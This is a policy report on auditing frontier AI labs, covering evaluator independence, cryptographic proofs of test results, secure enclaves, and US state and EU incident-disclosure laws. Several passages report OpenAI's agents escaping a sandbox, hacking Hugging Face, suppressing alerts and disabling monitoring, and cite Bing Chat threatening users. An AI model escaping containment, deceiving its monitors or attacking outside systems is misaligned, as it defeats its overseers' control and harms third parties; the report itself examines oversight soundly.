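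According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), on 3 December the White House gave the companies until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before anyone knows what the auditors must check. A company could pick a firm that is good at testing models and then find that the standards concern record-keeping, or it could use the month to argue for standards that its auditor finds easy to apply.

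OpenAI has said that its November agreements support its commitments under the Accord. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is central to an audit as Brundage and colleagues define it. METR may come closer to such an audit at Anthropic. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in September, the tasks he listed for them included checking that a company keeps its safety commitments.

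Because the Accord is voluntary, a company that misses the deadline or hires a friendly auditor mainly risks its reputation and its standing with the administration. Illinois law will require annual independent audits, but only from 2028.

### Whether evaluators get captured

Even a capable evaluator is of little use if it adopts the developer's point of view. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the independence rules for accountants.

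Financial auditing gives good reason to worry about evaluators who are paid by the companies they inspect. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid huge debts, and both firms collapsed soon afterwards. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, required lead partners to rotate every five years, and created a public board to inspect audit firms, but companies still pay their own auditors.

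Accenture's role at Anthropic resembles Andersen's old position more than METR's does. Anthropic named the consulting firm as its first embedded evaluator in September, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a damaging report about Claude could hurt its sales. When Anthropic announced the appointment, it said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

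An experiment in India suggests that pooled funding would work. Industrial plants in Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some of the plants, paid them from a central pool and retested some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the funding. Judging a frontier model is also far harder than measuring pollution, and an evaluator can be too generous without reporting a false number.

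Anthropic prefers to compare METR's team with the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank examiners work for regulators who can give orders. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab".

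Bank supervision also shows that independence is not enough. Silicon Valley Bank could not choose or dismiss its supervisors, and they had legal powers that METR lacks. Yet when the bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from them. The Federal Reserve's own *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough to make it quickly fix the ones they found.

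So far, METR doesn't look like a captured evaluator. It said Anthropic's public estimate could have been more informative, and it found holes in OpenAI's monitoring. But it relies on developers for access, though not for money, and an evaluator can lose access by being too blunt. METR has admitted that good relations with companies had affected its judgement calls, which suggests that this pressure is real.

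Pooled funding would not address a developer's power to end an evaluator's access. Requiring the developer to give several months' notice and publish its reasons would help more. OpenAI's protocols already include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, which can stop an evaluator from trying to win a job at the company it is judging. Assigning evaluators at random would be difficult while so few groups have the necessary skills, but random retesting needs only a second evaluator and the same files. The six companies in the Accord could pay for retesting from a common fund and have a body outside the industry choose which reports to retest.

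## Proving a claim without revealing the evidence

An evaluator's verdict helps only people who trust the evaluator. Hash commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and sealed computing environments can replace some of that trust with checks anyone can run. Each supports a narrow claim about secret evidence, usually narrower than the claim the evidence's holder wants the public to believe.

### Hash commitments

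A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the text "abc" into a 64-character code that begins ba7816bf, and changing one letter gives a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 code. So if someone publishes a file's code today and the file itself next year, readers can confirm that the file hasn't changed.

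Suppose a government tester wants to commit to a result before it talks to the developer. It writes "The model completed 37 of 100 attacks" and publishes the hash of that sentence. Anyone who guesses the wording can hash all 101 possible versions and see which one matches. Charles Hoskinson made this mistake with the title of Anthropic's lattice paper. The tester should add a long random number to the sentence before hashing it. With 256 random bits, a guesser would face 2^256 possibilities for each score, too many for any computer to try. To open the commitment, the tester publishes the sentence and the number, and anyone can hash them together and compare the result with the original hash.

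This shows that the tester had written the sentence by the time the code appeared, if someone else can confirm that date. It doesn't show that the model completed 37 attacks, or that completing them matters. A dishonest tester could commit to all 101 possible scores, each with its own random number, and later open only the one that suited it.

The defence against that trick is to account for every code. Anthropic partly does this in the ledger that grew out of its Mythos Preview commitments, where withdrawn entries stay listed with their codes. Anthropic also reveals each finding in stages. It first publishes only the code and a date. It adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery once the software's maintainer has the report, then the project's name and the type of bug when the disclosure period ends.

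Governments could use commitments with almost no effort or expense. If the Commerce Department had published a hash of its file on Fable 5 with the June order, the hash would have revealed nothing about the file's contents. A congressional committee that later obtained the file could still have used the hash to check that no official had added a test after the order.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

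A zero-knowledge proof lets the holder of a document prove a claim about it without ever revealing it, whereas opening a commitment requires revealing the document. Quanta Magazine's *How Do You Prove a Secret?* (2022) compares this to showing a friend that you know the way through a maze by reaching the far side within a time limit while the friend looks away. The idea grew out of work in the 1980s by Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff. An honest checker should be convinced if the statement is true, should almost never be convinced if it is false, and should learn nothing except that the statement is true.

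The classic example uses a network of dots joined by lines. Alice knows a route that visits every dot exactly once and returns to the start, which is very hard to find in a large network. Bob has the network but not the route.

1. Alice shuffles the names of the dots and redraws the network. For each pair of dots, she makes a separate commitment to whether a line joins them.
2. Bob tosses a coin.
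3. On heads, Alice opens every commitment and explains the shuffle, so Bob can see that she drew the right network. On tails, she opens only the lines on her route, so Bob can see a complete loop.

If Alice doesn't know a route, she can draw either the right network or a false one with an easy loop in it, so she can prepare for only one result of the toss. Bob catches her half the time. After 20 rounds, with a fresh shuffle each time, her chance of going uncaught is less than one in a million. Bob learns nothing about the route, because in each round he sees either a shuffled copy of a network he already has or a loop of dots with meaningless names.

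In a proof meant for the public, the prover derives the challenges from a hash of her own material instead of having a verifier choose them at random. She can't steer the hash towards easy challenges.

### Google's hidden circuit

In March 2026 Google's quantum computing group announced a way for a future quantum computer to break the elliptic-curve cryptography behind Bitcoin and Ethereum with far fewer computing resources. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) argued in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that researchers should stop publishing the details of better quantum attacks, but that defenders still needed estimates they could trust. An unsupported estimate might itself do damage, since a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence. Google therefore kept the method secret and published a zero-knowledge proof instead. The company added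 in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that it had engaged with the US government.

Two numbers largely determine the cost of the attack. Logical qubits are units of quantum memory protected against errors. Toffoli gates are operations that flip one qubit only if two others are both 1, and they account for most of the running time. Google had two versions of its circuit (the list of operations for the quantum computer to perform):

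| | Version with fewer qubits | Version with fewer gates |
|---|---|---|
| One point addition: logical qubits | 1,175 | 1,425 |
| One point addition: Toffoli gates | 2.7 million | 2.1 million |
| Whole attack: logical qubits | 1,200 | 1,450 |
| Whole attack: Toffoli gates | 90 million | 70 million |

The proof covers only the addition of two points on the curve, a step that the attack repeats 28 times. Each repetition also looks up values in a table, which takes 3 × 2^16, or about 197,000, gates. The version with fewer qubits therefore needs about (2.7 million + 0.197 million) × 28, or 81 million gates, and 16 extra qubits bring its total to 1,191. Both figures fit within the limits Google announced. The advance was in keeping both numbers low, since an earlier design needed only about 1,100 qubits but more than 100 billion gates.

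To make the proof, Google wrote a program that takes the secret circuit as input, publishes the circuit's hash, derives 9,024 test inputs from the circuit's contents, simulates the circuit on each of them, and checks that the answers are right and the resource use is within the stated limits. Other software then produced a short proof that this program had run successfully on some circuit with that hash.

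A circuit that gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs would have at most a 0.99^9,024 chance of passing all 9,024 tests, or about 1 in 2^130. The chance needs to be that small because a cheat could change the circuit slightly, get a new set of tests and try again. A few wrong answers don't matter, since the attack would still usually succeed.

The proof doesn't cover the most alarming figures. Babbush and colleagues estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could find a key in about nine minutes, after some preparation. That estimate depends on assumptions about the error rate and speed of a machine that doesn't exist yet. They also noted that the proof itself relies on elliptic curves, so a powerful enough quantum computer could forge it.

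### The forged proof

On 17 April the security firm Trail of Bits published a forged proof that passed Google's original checks. It appeared to describe a circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations instead of 17 million, and no Toffoli gates, but the circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the firm had exploited mistakes in the program that tested the circuits and had made no quantum breakthrough. One mistake let an invalid instruction take effect without adding to the gate count, and another let the circuit erase information, which this kind of quantum computation can't do.

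The cryptography correctly proved that Google's program had accepted a circuit, but the program shouldn't have accepted that circuit. Secrecy made the mistake more serious because people could have spotted the strange instructions if the circuit had been open, but they couldn't tell the forged proof from a genuine one. A count of zero gates looks suspicious, but someone actually trying to cheat would have chosen a believable number.

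Google patched the program and issued new proofs, and its scientific claims stood. It also changed how it hashed the circuits, so the codes in its revised paper differ from the originals. Google says the circuits are the same, but an outsider can't confirm that from the codes alone.

Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs "redistribute trust" from scientific experts to compilers, proof systems and cryptographers. Its researcher found the mistakes only because Google had published the testing program with good instructions. An agency that hid both its evidence and its testing program would be asking the public to trust the program, which is the part that failed in Google's case.

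### How long the secret lasted

Gidney, the Google researcher who found the improvement, had not expected the proofs to last the year. On 1 June, almost exactly two months after the announcement, Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, congratulated André Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, on being the first to match Google's circuits. The circuits in Schrottenloher's (2026) *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates.

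Bischoff gives a different timeline in *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*, writing that the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days. Gidney's date is more reliable, because he worked on the hidden circuits and could recognise a match. A preprint on a related step of the calculation appeared within days, which may explain the difference.

Google's own papers revealed the method. Four months before the announcement, the team had published a technique for saving space in multiplication, the most resource-intensive part of a point addition, and Schrottenloher worked out how it connected to the secret method. Gidney gives three further reasons to expect such secrets to fail: announcing a secret attracts people who want to uncover it, knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, and criminals can learn from a proof whom to threaten.

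The attention did lead to better circuits. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than 100 people and their AI agents improved a point-addition circuit on a public leaderboard. The score was the number of qubits multiplied by the number of gates, so lower scores were better. By 26 July the best score was about 1.5 billion, half that of Google's circuit. The contest's task was somewhat easier, because an ordinary computer supplied one of the two points. But a version suited to the full attack needed 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates, fewer of each than either of Google's circuits.

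Gidney now thinks "We should just publish openly." That is good advice for quantum attacks, since nobody can run them yet and two months of secrecy protected hardly anyone. It is less convincing for an attack that works on ordinary computers, because two months might be enough to repair the most important systems. But a useful proof of such an attack would have to name the system it breaks, and attackers would then know where to look. OpenAI and Anthropic would face this problem if they tried to prove the findings they withheld in 2026.

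### The cost of proofs about models

A developer could use the same approach to prove a test score. It would publish hashes of the model's weights and the test, run a program that gives the model the test and grades its answers, and prove that the program produced the stated score. *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) presents methods for proving claims about a model's performance and fairness while keeping its weights secret.

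The proof is hard to produce because it has to cover billions of calculations for every token (a word or part of a word). *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a small model by current standards, and that checking the proof took 2.4 seconds.

Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) compares them in picoseconds, or trillionths of a second, per token and per parameter (one of the numbers in the weights):

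| System | Model | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | 30.2 | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.48 to 0.75 | No |
| FlashProve | A much larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token | 0.56, counting only the parameters in use | Yes |

Better hardware accounts for part of the improvement. The systems also prove slightly different things, since zkLLM approximates some of the model's calculations while Sable reproduces every rounding.

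At FlashProve's rate, a model using 100 billion parameters per token would need 0.056 seconds of proving time for each token. A test with 1,000 questions and 1,000 tokens per question would take about 16 hours on one machine, which any developer could afford. A set of long hacking tasks might run to 100 million tokens and take 65 days, though the developer could divide the work among machines. These times would probably be longer in practice, because FlashProve's rate comes from texts of 1,024 tokens. In longer texts, attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, accounts for a larger share of the computation. *NanoZK* (2026) also identifies attention as the bottleneck.

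Proof methods that take less computation have drawbacks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a protocol that takes about 6 milliseconds to commit to a run and 12 to check it. But its proofs are about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and include some of the model's weights. The protocol might therefore suit an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement better than the public.

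Proofs about training are further from practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token sample, on models of up to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the weights took roughly another two minutes per billion parameters. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so a proof like this can only spot-check a training run.

Even a perfect proof of a test score would leave several things unproved. Customers may be using a different model from the one with the published hash. The developer may have trained the model on the test questions. It may also have made little effort to bring out the model's abilities, and no proof can show how hard it tried. The developer could also run the test many times with different random settings and prove only the most convenient score, though fixing the settings in advance would prevent this.

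### Tests that keep both sides' secrets

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, such as the NSA's test questions, and keeping them secret can conflict with what a developer wants to know. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines this conflict using sets of information.

Let I(M) be everything the model owner knows and I(E) everything the evaluator knows. The owner wants to keep part of its information, P(M), from the evaluator, so P(M) ∩ I(E) = ∅, meaning the two sets don't overlap. The evaluator needs another part of the owner's information, R(E), to do its work. Similarly, P(E) is what the evaluator wants to keep from the owner, and R(M) is what the owner needs from the evaluator.

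A privacy problem exists if either P(M) ∩ R(E) or P(E) ∩ R(M) is non-empty. If both are, the problem is mutual, because each side needs something the other wants to hide. For example, an agency may need a copy of a model without its safeguards, which the developer wants to keep private, while the developer wants the agency's classified questions to fix the problems they expose.

When evaluators test a model through the developer's own servers, the developer can record the questions. Bucknall and colleagues cite this risk as a reason OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, and not on the fully secret part. They find that existing arrangements rarely account for the evaluator's privacy.

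A secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer's processor, offers a way round this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a testing program, and both inspect it.
2. The enclave loads the program and signs its hash with a key that the chip's maker built in.
3. Each side checks the signature. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test inside the enclave and releases only the results both sides agreed on.

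An enclave should take far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, because the processor runs the test once and doesn't have to prove each calculation. But both sides have to trust the chip's maker and hope that nobody has found a way to read the sealed area. They also have to limit the results the enclave releases, because detailed results could reveal something about the weights or the questions.

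Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, recommend combining enclaves with physical and legal protections. They also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy its parameters. They preferred that evaluators work on the developer's premises but considered this unfeasible in March 2025. METR has since worked on site at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

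Enclaves suit fixed tests better than investigations. METR's staff had to follow unexpected leads when they studied the attack on Hugging Face, so they couldn't have written a program for the investigation in advance. But an enclave could let the NSA run its classified tests without showing the developer the questions or receiving a copy of the weights.

### What no proof can settle

These techniques work when a program can check the answer. Many questions about a restriction are not of that kind:

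| Question | What a technical proof can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did officials have this report before the order? | That the report existed by a certain date, if someone else recorded the commitment | Whether the report is true, or influenced anyone |
| Does this attack work? | That it succeeds against a particular piece of software in a simulation | How many important systems are exposed |
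| Did the model get this score? | That a model with a given hash did | Whether the test measures real danger |
| Could other models do the same? | The results for each model tested | Every model nobody tested |
| Are the safeguards free of universal jailbreaks? | That particular attempts failed | Whether a better attempt would succeed |
| Does the risk outweigh the benefit? | Nothing directly | Forecasts, and how much weight each group's losses deserve |

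The later rows mattered in the dispute over the June order. Proving that Amazon's technique had made Fable write exploit code would have settled little, because Anthropic and the government disagreed mainly about how dangerous that was.

Someone also has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in ordinary language. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the checked proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the checked version does solve the problem, but by a different argument. A press release about a dangerous model could differ from the proof behind it in a more misleading way. Readers of Google's announcement could easily have thought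 that Google had also proved the nine-minute estimate.

A proof also doesn't show whether its holder left out other evidence. A developer could prove nine reassuring test scores and never mention a tenth. To rule this out, it could commit to a full list of tests before running any of them, then reveal the list when it publishes the results. Readers would then know which scores were missing, though not necessarily what those scores were.

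## Disclosure laws that give different readers different amounts

A law can force a developer to reveal a result it would rather keep private, which no proof can do, and it can also set how much each reader gets. In an ideal system of tiered disclosure, the regulator gets the full record, an auditor works from a confidential file, and the public gets a summary without the dangerous or commercially sensitive parts. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suggest a simpler version, in which authorities read developers' safety documents in full and the public reads redacted copies.

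California, New York, Illinois and the EU have adopted rules of this kind, but only California's and the EU's were in force in December 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, both start on 1 January 2027. The state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which have over $500 million in annual revenue. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and a code of practice sets them out in detail for companies that sign it.

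### One incident, several readers

The three state laws list the same four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three of the kinds require actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures or kills someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

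Suppose a large developer discovers in March 2028 that a model used by its own engineers has been deceiving its monitors, and accepts that this is a reportable incident. It has 72 hours to tell the AI office in New York's Department of Financial Services, as well as Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. It has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If someone were in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it would have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

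The report can be brief, giving the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. None of the laws requires the developer to attach the model's logs, so even the regulator starts with a summary. Officials may pass the report to other parts of government, but all three laws exempt it from public-records requests.

An auditor could see more. Illinois requires large developers to hire one every year from 2028, and the auditor may read whatever is reasonably necessary for the audit. But the audit covers the developer's safety framework (its published rules for managing catastrophic risk) and related duties, and the incident-reporting rules are in a different part of the Act. The auditor would probably examine this incident only when checking whether the developer had followed its own procedure for handling it.

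The public would learn the least. Officials in each state must produce an annual report of anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Someone who read that California had reviewed one incident could not tell which company it concerned or whether the problem still existed.

### The Hugging Face attack under SB 53

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was an early test of these definitions. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because the law covers only death, injury or catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

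That conclusion is probably right, but KQED leaves out the category of deception. That category excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. If the agents deceived OpenAI to escape its controls, and this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, OpenAI might have had to report it. In October, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which looks closer still to that category. In both cases the developer is the first to judge whether the definition applies, and if it decides that it doesn't, the state may hear nothing.

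California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued it in November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI itself told Bonta's office about the roughly 80 losses of control cited in the suit. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had reported any of these cases under SB 53, because the reports are confidential. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

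The EU code fits the attack better. It requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the code's reporting duty applies even if the developer never releases the model.

A shorter deadline helps little if the developer doesn't notice the incident. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. Since the reporting deadlines run from discovery or something close to it, a company that monitors its models badly has less to report. The state laws require large developers to publish how they identify incidents, but let them choose the method.

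OpenAI has since promised to disclose more than the law requires. In its framework of 16 September, it commits to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Reuters also reports that AI companies often disclosed such escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

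### What developers may leave out

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
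| Deadline for incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Risks from internal use | Summary every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | The same, but the office must agree to a different schedule | The same, but the agency must agree to a different schedule | A general framework; a detailed report once the model is on the market |
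| Grounds for redacting published documents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | The same | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
| Duty to explain and keep redacted text | Yes, for five years | Yes, for five years | Yes, for five years; longer for audit reports | The AI Office receives the fuller text |
| What the regulator may demand | No power stated | It may add reporting rules | The audit report, with redactions | Documents, information and access to the model |
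| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under the three state laws, a developer may redact only what it needs to on one of the listed grounds. It must keep the original and, as far as secrecy allows, describe the kind of material it removed and why. But none of the laws gives the regulator an express right to read the original. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could presumably obtain it by subpoena, but his office would first have to decide that the company was worth investigating.

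These rules also apply only to text that a developer has written and then removed. The laws often require only summaries, and a developer that leaves an awkward result out of a summary has redacted nothing, so it does not have to explain the omission. All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This should discourage the worst omissions, but usually only someone who has seen the underlying evidence can tell that a summary is misleading.

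In Illinois, a developer will have to show its auditor unredacted versions of its published documents, though it may make the auditor work on its premises and forbid notes or copies. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, so Accenture's partnership with Anthropic might disqualify it from auditing Anthropic. The auditor's fee also can't depend on the findings.

Oddly, the Illinois General Assembly gave state officials less information than it gave the auditor. The developer sends officials a redacted copy of the audit report, and even if they ask for access, they get a redacted version. But another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. An amendment giving officials the full report would bring Illinois much closer to the ideal.

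Under the EU's code of practice, the AI Office receives a detailed report on each of the most capable models by the time it goes on the market. Developers may redact the report only where national security laws require it. That exception could matter a great deal for American developers, because their government might classify the findings that European officials most need to read. The AI Act also lets the Commission demand further documents and run its own evaluation of a model.

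Outsiders can find a possible breach by reading what a company has published. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI disputed this and said that a statement in its safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its framework. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Under all three state laws, only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalties.

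### Models that never leave the company

Kwon and Casper describe the normal sequence, in which a regulator establishes that an activity falls under its authority, demands information, checks compliance and then enforces the rules. When a company uses a model only internally, even a regulator with strong powers may be unable to complete the first step. Whether the law applies depends on facts such as how much computing power was used to train the model, what the model can do and what the company does with it. The regulator can't compel the company to reveal those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

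Their clearest example is a federal bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights from the developers it covers. But the department would have to know which companies to ask, and the bill's ban on non-compliant models takes effect only when a developer makes a model available outside the company. A company could use a powerful model internally for years, in breach of the bill, and the department might never find out.

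New York partly solves the problem by requiring large developers to register, and Illinois has since done the same. A developer must file its name, addresses, main owners and contacts before it builds or runs a frontier model in the state, but it doesn't have to list its models. For the biggest companies, the harder problem is learning which models exist, and registration doesn't solve it. Officials already know about OpenAI and Google, but they can't ask for the test results of an internal model they have never heard of.

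A well-funded developer with little revenue is easier to miss. Such a company must report critical safety incidents if its model is large enough, but it doesn't have to register, and all three state laws fine only large developers for failing to report. A laboratory that trained a powerful model and sold nothing could therefore leave an incident unreported at little legal risk.

The state laws also require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but they don't define the word. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a model in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools throughout February. The model may be far more capable by March, but if the company considers each change minor, it doesn't have to disclose any of them before the next quarterly summary. The EU code ties reassessment to changes in a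 model's abilities, but it too lets the developer judge which changes are material.

Kwon and Casper suggest that legal duties could instead depend on what a model does, for example whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to check, but it would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose specific contents for the reports. They include models that customers can also use, as long as the developer gives them sensitive internal work such as writing training code or evaluating other models. They want developers to disclose these models' abilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Among other things, a developer would disclose how long its models work without human direction,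 what proportion of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and whether it has tested if a model can fool its monitors. The detail would vary by reader:

| Subject | Public version | Version for regulators or trusted third parties |
|---|---|---|
| How an internal model is related to public ones | Released after a short delay | Provided at once |
| Computing power used by internal models | A high-level or normalised figure | Detailed figures, such as hours of processor time |
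| What the models do | General tasks, such as coding | The systems they work on and how much autonomy they have |

Publishing some of these figures could do harm. If one company revealed that it had shifted most of its computing power to internal models, its rivals might hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues answer that developers can give such figures to regulators alone. They concede that confidential reports could still alarm regulators about a company's practices, but alerting regulators to such practices is surely one of the main reasons to require the reports.

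New York could adopt much of this without a new law. The state legislature authorised the AI office to consider additional reporting and publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. Officials could use that power to have companies answer a fixed set of questions instead of submitting vague quarterly summaries, and could then compare the answers.

All three states may also accept a designated federal standard in place of some or all of their own rules if it is equivalent or stricter. In that case, only New York requires developers to send the state copies of the incident reports they file with federal authorities. The White House's unpublished testing framework is unlikely to qualify unless state officials can read it.

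### Whistleblowers and secret material

When a company fails to report something, an employee may be the only person who can. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the Act, if the employees have reasonable cause to believe what they report. It also forbids contracts that prevent such reports. A confidentiality agreement therefore can't stop a covered employee from giving the attorney general relevant trade secrets.

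The California Legislature limited its frontier AI whistleblower protections to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a dangerous model while doing unrelated work would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The frontier AI protections apply only to disclosures made to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and covered colleagues with authority to deal with the problem. Illinois adds its emergency management agency to this list.

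Neither list includes journalists or independent evaluators. Whatever the truth about the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, these provisions of SB 53 would not have protected a disclosure made only to METR. Adding accredited evaluators to the list of recipients would close this gap.

Classified material is harder to report. Federal law overrides SB 53 where the two conflict, and SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. An employee who learned of a danger through classified work therefore couldn't safely assume that California's law allowed them to report it to the state. They could report it to a federal authority, but only through someone cleared to receive the material, and that authority might be the one that ordered the secrecy.

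SB 53 provides fairly strong protection against retaliation. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who made a report monthly updates. The New York Act has no whistleblower provisions, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act.

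Kwon and Casper consider whistleblowers essential, because penalties are useless if nobody detects the violation. But an insider has to notice a problem, recognise its legal significance and risk their career to report it. In a small safety team, colleagues could probably guess who had sent an anonymous report.

### Rules meant to produce evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that whether legislators should wait for better evidence before regulating AI depends on the kind of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the evidence that legislators lack.

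Waiting may not produce more evidence, since companies choose what to reveal. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help an opponent in court. A duty to document risks would prevent companies from keeping no record.

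They list 15 measures of this kind, including registration, risk assessments, incident reports, outside audits and whistleblower protection. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine as of February 2025 and the United States only one, a government institute for studying AI. The state laws have since added several, at least for the developers they cover.

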